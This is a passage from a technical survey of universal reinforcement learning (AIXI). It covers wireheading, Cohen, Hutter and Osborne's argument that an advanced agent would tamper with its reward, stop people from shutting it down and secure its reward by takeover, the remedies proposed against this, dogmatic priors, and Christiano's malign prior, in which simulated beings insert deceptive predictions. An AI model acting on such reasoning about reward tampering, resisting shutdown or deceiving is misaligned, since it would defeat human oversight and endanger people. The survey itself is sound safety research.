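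The agent plans six steps ahead. It first looks for the dispenser normally, but once it is within six steps of the special tile, it gives up the search and heads straight there. From then on, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful. Since it heads for the tile before ever standing on it, its model must already include what the tile does. The demo therefore shows that ordinary planning over a small class leads to wireheading, but not that an agent would discover the opportunity by itself.

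Aslanides found another problem with knowledge-seeking agents. Two of these agents seek improbable percepts, much as Ring and Orseau's agent does. When Aslanides put them next to a tile that emits random percepts, they stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third agent, which seeks changes in its own beliefs, ignored it. Ring and Orseau's argument uses deterministic environments, where every surprise rules out some hypotheses. In a noisy world, an agent can ignore a delusion box and still get stuck on a genuine but useless signal.

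### Intended reward and received reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, gives a reason why an agent would come to suspect that it can tamper with its reward. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

It starts from a favourable case. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Cohen compares two models of this set-up. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, it is the number that the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward equally well. Bayes' rule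 then leaves their relative weights where they started:

$$\frac{w(\text{distal}\mid h)}{w(\text{proximal}\mid h)} = \frac{w(\text{distal})}{w(\text{proximal})}.$$

More data of the same kind will not change this, but an experiment will. The agent can hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent's program receives whatever the camera sends, so the reward is 1, which refutes the distal model. After that, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and keeping people from interfering. The magic box is only an illustration, since any way of delivering reward involves a physical process that an agent might tamper with.

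The conclusion rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption about the agent or its situation | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Agents that someone deliberately designs to plan differently |
| It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model | Chess programs and other agents with a simple, closed task |
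| Experiments cost it little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some way to secure its reward against everyone else | Agents with few ways to affect the world |
| It can beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win | Agents not much more capable than the people opposing them |

Of these, the assumption about bias depends most on the prior. A chess program can explain its rewards with a very simple model in which it gets them for winning. To consider the proximal model, it would have to represent a planet with a computer on it that someone could tamper with. But an agent that works in the world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

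Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example and the proximal model takes 10 more bits to describe than the distal one, so its weight is about 1/1,000. A 50-step test is then worthwhile if the agent will act for more than about 120,000 steps. If the proximal model takes 100 more bits, the agent would need to act for about $10^{32}$ steps. A test that forgoes reward for only one step is worthwhile over a lifetime of 1,000 steps if the proximal model has a weight of at least 0.23%.

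None of the six assumptions requires a universal prior or an incomputable agent. Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". This conclusion depends on the last two assumptions, which concern the balance of power between the agent and everyone else. Without them, an agent may still have an incentive to tamper with its reward but be unable to succeed.

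### Objections and replies

One objection from the interviewers on Hear This Idea was that the operators could cover the camera themselves during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that this changes the proximal model only slightly, to "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button", which still fits all the data. He conceded that many such measures together might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and said he would like people to study this.

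Another objection was that an agent able to take over the world could more easily overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen accepted that it might, but pointed out that people would then shut it down, so it would still have to stop them. It would also have no reason to settle for being fairly secure, because if it values only reward, cutting the chance of losing that reward from one in a million to one in ten million is worth any energy it has no other use for.

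The interviewers also asked whether several advanced agents might keep one another in check. Cohen thinks that one agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and that the others would have no reason to refuse. This argument applies to overseers that are long-term reward maximizers with compatible goals. For two agents with directly opposed goals, Cohen predicts only that the stand-off would be unstable, and he supports this with an analogy, not a proof.

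The most far-reaching objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all, and the researcher Alex Turner has argued that they don't optimize it. One of the interviewers compared training to dog breeding, where always breeding from the best performer in a litter produces dogs that do the trick, though none has ever wanted a treat. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must work out during each game what counts as success, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with that observation. Cohen adds that it would take very strong evidence to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

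The reply applies to agents that must learn new goals as they go. It is weaker for a system whose goal is fixed by the end of training. Whether trained models seek reward is an empirical question. The objection does not affect AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

Cohen accepts that short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that maximizes only its next five rewards has too little time to benefit from experiments or from a takeover that needs years of preparation. The design of boxed myopic agents, which maximize only the reward received during an episode in a sealed room, relies on this short-sightedness.

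### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard proposes that the agent should not maximize a signal at all. It first learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations. It then computes utility from what the model implies about the state of the world:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

Here $q$ is the most probable model given the history $h$, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states.

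One of Hibbard's examples has a variable $s$ that takes a new random value, true or false, every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of $s$. It can observe $s$, but it can also overwrite its observations. If it doesn't alter them, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes them, it loses track of $s$ and its average drops to 0.5. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone, because its utility depends on $s$ itself, which faking them would not change.

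The agent has an incentive to keep observing because its environment is random. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need its senses and would have no particular reason to protect them. Hibbard also shows that such an agent would not rewrite its own utility function to make it easier to satisfy, provided that it changes itself only for a strict gain and the environment cannot read or alter its program.

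The proposal does not depend on Solomonoff induction. Hibbard shows that the utility function is computable if the agent uses finite models and its algorithm for matching the designer's description to something in the model always finishes.

That matching is the hard part, because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must refer to things by description. In Hibbard's example, an agent has utility 1 when John Smith is healthy, so it has to find both John Smith and his health in whatever model it learns. The description may match nothing, and Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in arbitrary environments. The only evidence that the method prevents self-delusion is two examples, and there is no general theorem.

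The note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

The reply does not cover the case where an accurate model contains two things that fit the designer's description. For example, a detailed model of a hospital includes both the patient's health and the reading on the monitor. If the agent ties "health" to the reading, it can satisfy its utility function by faking the reading. The ambiguity between the distal and proximal models therefore recurs in the interpretation of the goal.

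### Learning utility from reward

A utility function for a vague goal, such as making people happy, is hard to write down, so *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) lets the agent learn the function from its rewards. A human evaluator with true utility function $u^*$ sees the state $s$ and gives an inner reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives $r = d_s(u^*(s))$, where $d_s$ represents any tampering with the signal in that state. It treats $r$ as evidence about $u^*$ and tries to maximize $u^*$ rather than $r$.

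Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, the agent's expected utility equals its expected reward, so this achieves nothing. The two are equal because the agent can alter the evidence to suggest a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, under which the neutral position is worth 0 and losing is worth $-1$. It gives probability 1/3 to a mistaken one, under which losing is worth $+1$. Suppose it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read 1. Only the mistaken hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain of that hypothesis and assigns its plan a value of 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose and cheat.

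To block this, Everitt and Hutter compare two of the agent's beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will report $r$ in state $s$. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the true utility of $s$, given the agent's beliefs about utility functions. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ to which the action might lead. In the chess example, the agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1, but gives only a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1. The constraint therefore rules out the plan. Losing honestly is still allowed, but it is worth $\frac23(-1)+\frac13(1) = -\frac13$, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

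Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent's objective no longer depends on the reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. This works because no permitted action shifts the agent's beliefs about utility in a direction it can foresee, though the agent can still learn from what it observes. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look should not tell you whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

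The constraint was tested in a toy model with 20 states, in which the sensor could be honest, inverted, stuck at the worst reading or stuck at the best. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose the sensor stuck at the best reading. The constrained agent inferred the correct prior over utility functions from two states that the experimenters had certified as honest. Under most settings, the constraint restricted it to honest states.

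The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions as an open problem. The designer must also supply beliefs about utility that agree exactly with the agent's reward forecasts wherever the sensor is accurate, which in practice means identifying some of those states in advance. Everitt and Hutter don't know how much of the result would hold if the two agreed only roughly. They ask whether Solomonoff-style priors over both environments and utility functions could be made consistent enough. In this case, moving from a small class to the universal one makes a safety result harder to prove.

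The constraint also allows some tampering. In the neutral position, both hypotheses predict a reward of 0, so the agent may fix its sensor at 0, though it has no incentive to do so.

### Corrupted rewards in finite decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) asks what an agent can achieve if some of its observed rewards are false. It uses finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which differ in corrupt states.

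If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every case. For example, an agent might choose between state A, with an observed reward of 1, and state B, with an observed reward of 0. These observations are correct in one world, but in a second world A's true reward is 0 and B's is 1. The agent receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction $f$ of its time in A, it loses $1-f$ per step in the first world and $f$ in the second, so it loses at least half a point per step in at least one of them.

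The general theorem is that for every policy there is a world in which that policy's loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer in any world. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the missing information is not in the data. The agent's designers have to add it through assumptions or another source of evidence.

One such source is feedback that the agent receives about a state while in other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only report on a state's reward comes from the state itself, so the agent cannot check a corrupt state's report against any other. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if at most $q$ states are corrupt and at least $2q+1$ different states provide reports on each state. With two corrupt states and five reports, for example, at least three of the reports are true, and the agent can go with the majority.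 The guarantee fails if the agent can corrupt more than $q$ sources, which it could do if, as Cohen assumes, it can seize every channel.

Their other remedy, which builds on Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives up maximization. Suppose 100 states have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one worthless state falsely shows a reward of 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward goes to the false state and stays there. Suppose instead that the agent picks at random among the states that show at least 0.9 and stays in the one it picks. At least ten of these are genuine and one is false, so its expected true reward is at least $0.9 \times \frac{10}{11}$, or about 0.82.

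The method works only if good states are common, corrupt states are rare, and the agent can reach and stay in whichever state it picks. If only one genuine state showed a reward of 0.9 or more, the agent would end up in the corrupt state half the time.

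## How the choice of universal prior changes what AIXI does

The arguments about tampering hold for any prior that gives tampering enough weight. Much of AIXI's other behaviour depends on which universal prior it starts with, but under every universal prior there are some computable environments where it never becomes optimal, even on average over time. Hutter conjectured the opposite in 2004, and Orseau disproved his conjecture in 2010.

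*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, defines two versions of asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ goes to 0 in every environment $\mu$ of a class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to 0, which lets the agent keep running tests that lose reward as long as they become rare. Orseau's proof rules out even the weak version for any Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments, so no choice of universal machine makes AIXI asymptotically optimal.

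*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how such an agent fails. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives a reward of 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action always gives 0, and weight $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$. Its discount factor is 0.9.

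At step 0, the risky action yields reward with probability 1/4. Trying it once, and returning to the safe action if it fails, is worth $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$. This is more than the 0.5 from always playing safe, so the agent explores. If the agent instead tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0, that rules out every starting step up to 100 and leaves "never" with a weight of 102/103. A later test is then worth at most $\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}$, or about 0.455, so the agent never tests again. If the risky action starts yielding reward at step 101, the agent gets only half the available reward forever.

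An agent that gives up before step 100 does no better. If all its tests fail, it eventually stops testing, and one of its hypotheses is that the payments start just after its last test. A program can calculate every number here, so this failure does not depend on incomputability.

### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

Any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, programs for the old machine become at most $c$ bits longer on the new one. A Solomonoff predictor that makes at most $n$ mistakes on a sequence with the old machine therefore makes at most $n + c$ with the new one.

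The constant can matter. Sterkenburg points out that for any one sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference in complexity arbitrarily large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to approximate one machine's mixture and then tested on another's. Its average-case guarantee still holds, but the two priors' weights can differ by a factor of $4^c$, where $c$ is the length of the interpreter in bits. For a 10-bit interpreter, that is about a million.

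A predictor with a bad prior eventually recovers because it sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted. But an agent that wrongly believes an action is disastrous avoids it and never receives the evidence that would correct the belief. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use this difference in two constructions to show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee of recovery.

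### The indifference prior

The first construction makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. Suppose the agent acts for $m$ steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define a new universal machine that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. Where the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program, which runs as it would on the original machine.

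All $2^m$ masks are equally likely, so the flipped actions are uniformly random whatever the agent does. The percepts it expects therefore do not depend on its choices, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

A small class can produce the same effect. Suppose exactly one of two levers gives a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, and the class contains all 1,024 possible patterns with equal weight. Past rewards then don't help predict which lever will be rewarded next, so every policy has an expected total reward of 5.

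Imitating the old machine on the new one takes $m$ extra bits, so a lifetime of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 extra bits. The new machine also has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural and note that prediction has a similar problem, since a limit of more than 1,000 mistakes still allows a predictor to get all of the first 1,000 symbols wrong. If the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the agent's later actions matter again.

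### The dogmatic prior

The second construction needs far fewer bits. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, as the dogma, and let $\xi$ be any universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces the same percepts as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. From its first departure onward, $\nu$ pays zero reward forever. They then form a new mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

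This is still a universal mixture, because $\xi$ gives positive weight to every environment in the class and $\xi'$ contains a share of $\xi$.

The environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts while the agent follows $\pi$, so their posterior weights stay at $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$. Following $\pi$ is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ under both. Any other action has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value under the mixture is at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$.

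With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the zero-reward environment keeps $1/1.01$ of the posterior, or about 99%, however long the agent lives, so the expected value of deviating is at most 0.0099. The agent will therefore follow a policy that it expects to bring only 2% of the maximum reward, even if another action would bring all of it. Any reward above zero after a deviation would refute $\nu$, but the agent never deviates and so never observes this evidence.

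Leike and Hutter calculate that the bad machine needs only $\lceil -\log_2 0.01\rceil = 7$ extra bits to imitate the good one. Switching to the bad machine would raise the upper limit on a sequence predictor's mistakes by 7, but an agent that switches can lose almost all its reward. To imitate the bad machine, the good machine needs a description of it, including the dogma. This description can still be short if the dogma is simple, such as "do nothing".

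Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its dogma gets every third bit right. It will average 1/3 per step forever, less than it would by guessing at random. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about its next reward will abandon the dogma. Once it has learned that the dogma is about to be wrong, it expects no reward for obeying, so it has nothing to lose by deviating.

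### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu.$$

AIXI maximizes the average value measured from the start of its life, so it gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same universal machine as AIXI.

With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum. To show this, Leike and Hutter start from the worst possible policy for the test and copy its first steps into a finite table. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps determine the score to within 0.01. Because the table is computable, it can serve as the dogma in a dogmatic prior, and AIXI with that prior will follow it. The same method can make any computable policy, including "do nothing", score close to the maximum under some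 machine.

Changing how the test weights environments can also make AIXI score badly, even if AIXI itself stays the same. For example, the test could put 99.9% of its weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action would score at least 0.999.

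Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy is supposedly better than a policy $\pi$, there is a history on which the two first choose different actions. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever after $\pi$'s action and 0 forever after any other action, so the other policy does worse than $\pi$ in that environment.

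This environment needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is trivial even for classes much smaller than AIXI's. Leike and Hutter conclude that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine.

### The same failure with two environments

Leike and Hutter say that their examples apply to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, provided one can choose the prior weights freely. The dogmatic prior works with only two hypotheses, a kind environment and a harsh one. Lever A gives a reward of 0.1 per step in both. Lever B gives a reward of 1 per step in the kind environment, but in the harsh one, pulling it once reduces every reward to zero from then on. In this example, the prior gives the harsh environment a weight of 99%.

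Staying with A has an expected reward of 0.1. Pulling B has an expected reward of $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$, so the agent stays with A and learns nothing about B. If B actually gives a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.9 per step forever, even though its model class contains the true environment.

The failure requires this class to include the harsh environment, an altered copy of the kind one, with a large enough weight. Without the harsh environment, the agent pulls B immediately. The failure does not depend on incomputability, because the class has a trivially computable mixture, or on exact maximization, because an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.05 would still refuse B. Occasional random pulls would reveal which environment the agent is in, but would ruin the agent if the environment were harsh.

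Leike and Hutter name one notable exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. In this class, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

The lever example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that in the harsh environment the zero rewards last for only 100 steps. Pulling B then loses an expected $0.99 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 9.9$ points and gains an expected $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ points for each step the agent has left. Pulling B therefore raises the expected total reward if the agent looks more than 1,100 steps ahead.

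AIXI's environment class always contains permanently harsh environments, and the choice of universal machine determines how much prior weight they get. If some machines were natural and others contrived, one could dismiss the dogmatic prior as an artefact of a contrived machine.

### Whether any universal machine is privileged

A machine could be called natural if it and some reference machine can imitate each other with short interpreters, but Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the question to the choice of reference machine. The dogmatic machine also meets one of the two requirements with a 7-bit interpreter. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt by Markus Müller, who treated switching between machines as a random process in which shorter interpreters made a switch more likely. The natural machines would be those where the process spent most of its time in the long run,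 but Müller found that the process has no stationary distribution.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead averages over all machines by placing a prior over them, and proves that this gives the same class of priors as before. The average depends on how much weight each machine gets, so the arbitrary choice remains. The paper adds that any natural subclass of machines would have to exclude some ways of weighting them.

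*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) defines simplicity relative to what the learner already knows, rather than absolutely. It gives the universal machine a tape $q$ that contains all the information the learner already has, so a program counts as short if it is short given $q$. For example, if $q$ contains the right background information, "text of Hamlet" is a short description of a long play. The main theorem is that a rival predictor can beat this learner only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that $q$ lacks, apart from a constant that depends on the machine.

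For prediction, this reasonably answers the objection that the machine is arbitrary, but it does not rule out dogmatic agents. The theorem concerns errors on a sequence the learner observes in any case, and the dogmatic machine satisfies it with a constant only a few bits larger.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, find a part of the preference for simplicity that does not depend on the machine. Their result, which is also about prediction, bounds the number of bits needed to encode $n$ data points from a suitable source using Solomonoff's prior. The length of the statistical model's description adds only a constant to the bound, but the model also contributes a term that grows with $\log n$, with a coefficient that depends on the model's geometry.

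The choice of prior may be a problem for prediction too. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two replies made in defense of the method don't work together. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine by saying that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and they answer the objection that the prior is incomputable by saying that computable approximations exist. But these approximations need not converge to one another. Convergence would not be enough for an agent anyway, because it holds only on-policy, meaning for the actions the agent actually takes.

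*Realism about the external world* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a theory of this kind predicts only what holds for every universal machine. By that standard, the theory predicts almost nothing about how AIXI acts, because Leike and Hutter prove that for a finite lifetime, every policy is AIXI's policy under some universal machine.

### More exploration, and what it costs

No one has shown that any particular prior is the right one, so researchers have tried to correct bad priors by making the agent explore more than a reward maximizer would.

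| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee in computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When it expects the information to bring in more reward than it costs | None; it may stop too early |
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment from its posterior and acts optimally for it over a whole interval, then draws again | Expected shortfall goes to 0 |
| BayesExp | When the expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold | Weak asymptotic optimality, if its planning horizon grows slowly enough |
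| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong asymptotic optimality with geometric discounting |

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal under reasonable discounting. Inq avoids this limit by randomizing. Occasional random actions are not enough in general because, as Cohen and colleagues note, some features of an environment may become visible less and less often.

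These methods overcome dogmatic priors. In the two-lever example, a Thompson sampler draws the kind environment in one interval in a hundred and pulls B. If the environment is kind, the sampler earns 1 per step from then on.

If the environment is harsh, however, the sampler ends up with zero reward forever. Its weights do not change while it pulls A, so it is certain to eventually draw the kind environment and pull B. Averaged over its own prior, its long-run reward is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01$ per step, a tenth of what the cautious agent gets. It is still asymptotically optimal in both environments, because every action is optimal once they all give zero reward. Leike accepts that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain a reward.

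Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation it meets infinitely often. They assume that the true environment offers no way to approach maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent tries some plan only $n-1$ times in such a situation. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the $n$th try and then gives the maximal reward of 1 forever. The agent would behave the same way in that environment and miss the reward, so it would not be strongly asymptotically optimal.

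If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving endless tries is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only by losing access to such plans. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, where the dangerous plan may remain available on rare occasions.

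This proof, like the dogmatic prior, depends on closure under alteration. It uses copies of the environment that give full reward after some event, whereas the dogmatic prior uses copies that give zero. Pessimistic agents use zero-reward copies for protection. The argument works with a class of finite-state environments if a finite-state machine can recognize the situation and the plan. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, but the Thompson sampler with two levers is computable and ends up the same way.

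The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and an agent that gives a hidden reward a weight of $10^{-30}$ may take an astronomically long time to look for it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous world, and that AIXI's willingness to stop exploring seems reasonable. They propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring.

### Reasoners inside the prior

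In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior can mislead its user even if nobody has picked a bad machine. Mark Xu sets out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a stream of data and plans to base an important decision on the prediction. One program that predicts the data simulates our universe and outputs the readings of the right sensor. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve.

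These beings may realize that programs like the one that runs their world contribute to the prior. They could then simulate our universe and place correct predictions wherever their world's program is likely to read its output from. After enough correct predictions, that program would have a large posterior weight, and they could insert one false prediction at a moment that matters to them.

Both programs fit the past data, so their weights depend on their lengths. Xu guesses, based on the Game of Life, a simple grid world whose rules fit into a few bytes, that a universe with intelligent life takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. The observations before an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes of information, so even the best programs are long, and the extra universe adds little to their length.

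The simulated beings also have an advantage because they can ignore users whose prior gives their universe little weight. Xu guesses that this leaves one in a million to one in a billion users. They can also ignore the 999 in 1,000 decisions that are unimportant, which brings the total advantage to 30 to 40 bits.

One objection is that a program that tells the truth and then lies must be longer than one that always tells the truth. Xu replies that the beings themselves decide to lie, so the lie takes no extra code.

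*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains where the beings' advantage comes from. Solomonoff's prior does not favour data from a computer on an inhabited planet over data from, say, the inside of a star. A program that models our universe directly therefore needs bits to single out that computer, whereas beings who want to influence decisions consider only decision makers. But the argument also requires the other universe to be simple, to produce life fairly early, to have enormous computing power, and to contain beings who care about influencing other universes. The author no longer finds the argument obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

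The limit on the predictor's mistakes also limits the damage a deceptive program can do. Suppose the deceptive program has 1,000 times the weight of the honest one and falsifies one bit. The predictor gives the true bit a probability of about 1/1,001, so its loss is about 10 bits, and the true bit then refutes the deceptive program. The honest program's length limits how often this can happen, but one false prediction may be enough to cause harm if it leads to an irreversible decision.

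*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings live inside a computable program, so they cannot calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can at most simulate someone who uses a computable approximation. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, and the program they live in is extremely slow. Their simulation would also have to contain a copy of their own world, which would always lag behind the original, so they would learn which of their outputs mattered only after producing it.

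A commenter answers that rough knowledge is enough, since one of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without simulating the government. The author replies that in a self-referential problem, a small approximation error may completely change the outcome. The exchange is informal, and neither side has a model that settles the question.

The argument needs hypotheses that can run for an enormous time without penalty, but it does not need incomputability. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests limiting the prior to programs up to a fixed length and running time. This predictor is computable and still has a version of the bound on mistakes. If the time limit is too short to simulate a universe, the prior excludes Christiano's deceptive programs, along with any honest program that simulates ours. If the limit is long enough,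 the prior includes both kinds, and the predictor is still computable in principle.

A prior that divides each program's weight by its running time would also weaken the argument. A program that runs $2^{100}$ times as long as its rival would lose 100 bits, more than the 30 to 40 bits of advantage that the simulated beings have by Xu's guesses. The commenters disagree about whether a time-limited search might instead find a fast predictor with goals of its own. Such a predictor could keep its total error low and still choose when to be wrong, so the limit on mistakes would not exclude it.

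## Missing probability read as a chance of death

AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure: because some of its programs stop printing percepts, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

Suppose three programs fit everything so far, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first predicts that the next percept is a 0 and the second predicts a 1, but the third will never print anything again. The mixture assigns probability 0.5 to a 0 and 0.3 to a 1, so the loss is 0.2.

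Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can filter out the programs that stop, though a designer might want to leave them out. A finite run cannot confirm that a program will print forever, so any algorithm that lists every program that prints forever will also list some that stop.

Defining the mixture without these programs does not help, because for some universal machines no program's estimates converge to the result. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* with a machine that has, for each number $n$, a program that prints $n+1$ ones and a zero, then keeps printing zeros only as long as a series of searches keeps succeeding. The rest of the machine treats ones and zeros alike. If only programs that print forever count, the string of $n+1$ ones and a zero therefore outweighs the string of $n+1$ zeros and a one exactly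 when the searches succeed forever. Leike and Hutter choose the searches so that no converging estimates can determine, for every $n$, whether they do.

Solomonoff's remedy was to keep all the programs and rescale the remaining probabilities, to 0.625 and 0.375 in the example. The rescaled prior is limit computable and predicts just as well. But AIXI as usually defined does not rescale, so its behaviour depends on how its value function treats the missing 0.2.

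### A hidden state with zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The agent chooses each action based on a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again.

They compare this with a more familiar model, in which the environment enters a terminal state and sends the same special percept forever, with a reward of 0. For any environment $\mu$, they build a second environment that enters this state with probability exactly $L_\mu(ha)$, and prove that every policy has the same value in both. Ordinary percepts have the same probabilities in the two environments, and the terminal percepts add nothing to the value because their reward is 0. AIXI therefore plans as if its world had a terminal state with zero reward, although nobody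 specified one. The proof uses the recursive value, which counts the rewards an agent collects before a history ends.

If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction, because such an action is worth 0. If all rewards are negative, continuing is always worth less than 0, so the agent ends the interaction as soon as it has an action that is certain to do so. Moving the reward range from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$ therefore makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it.

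### What a shift in rewards changes

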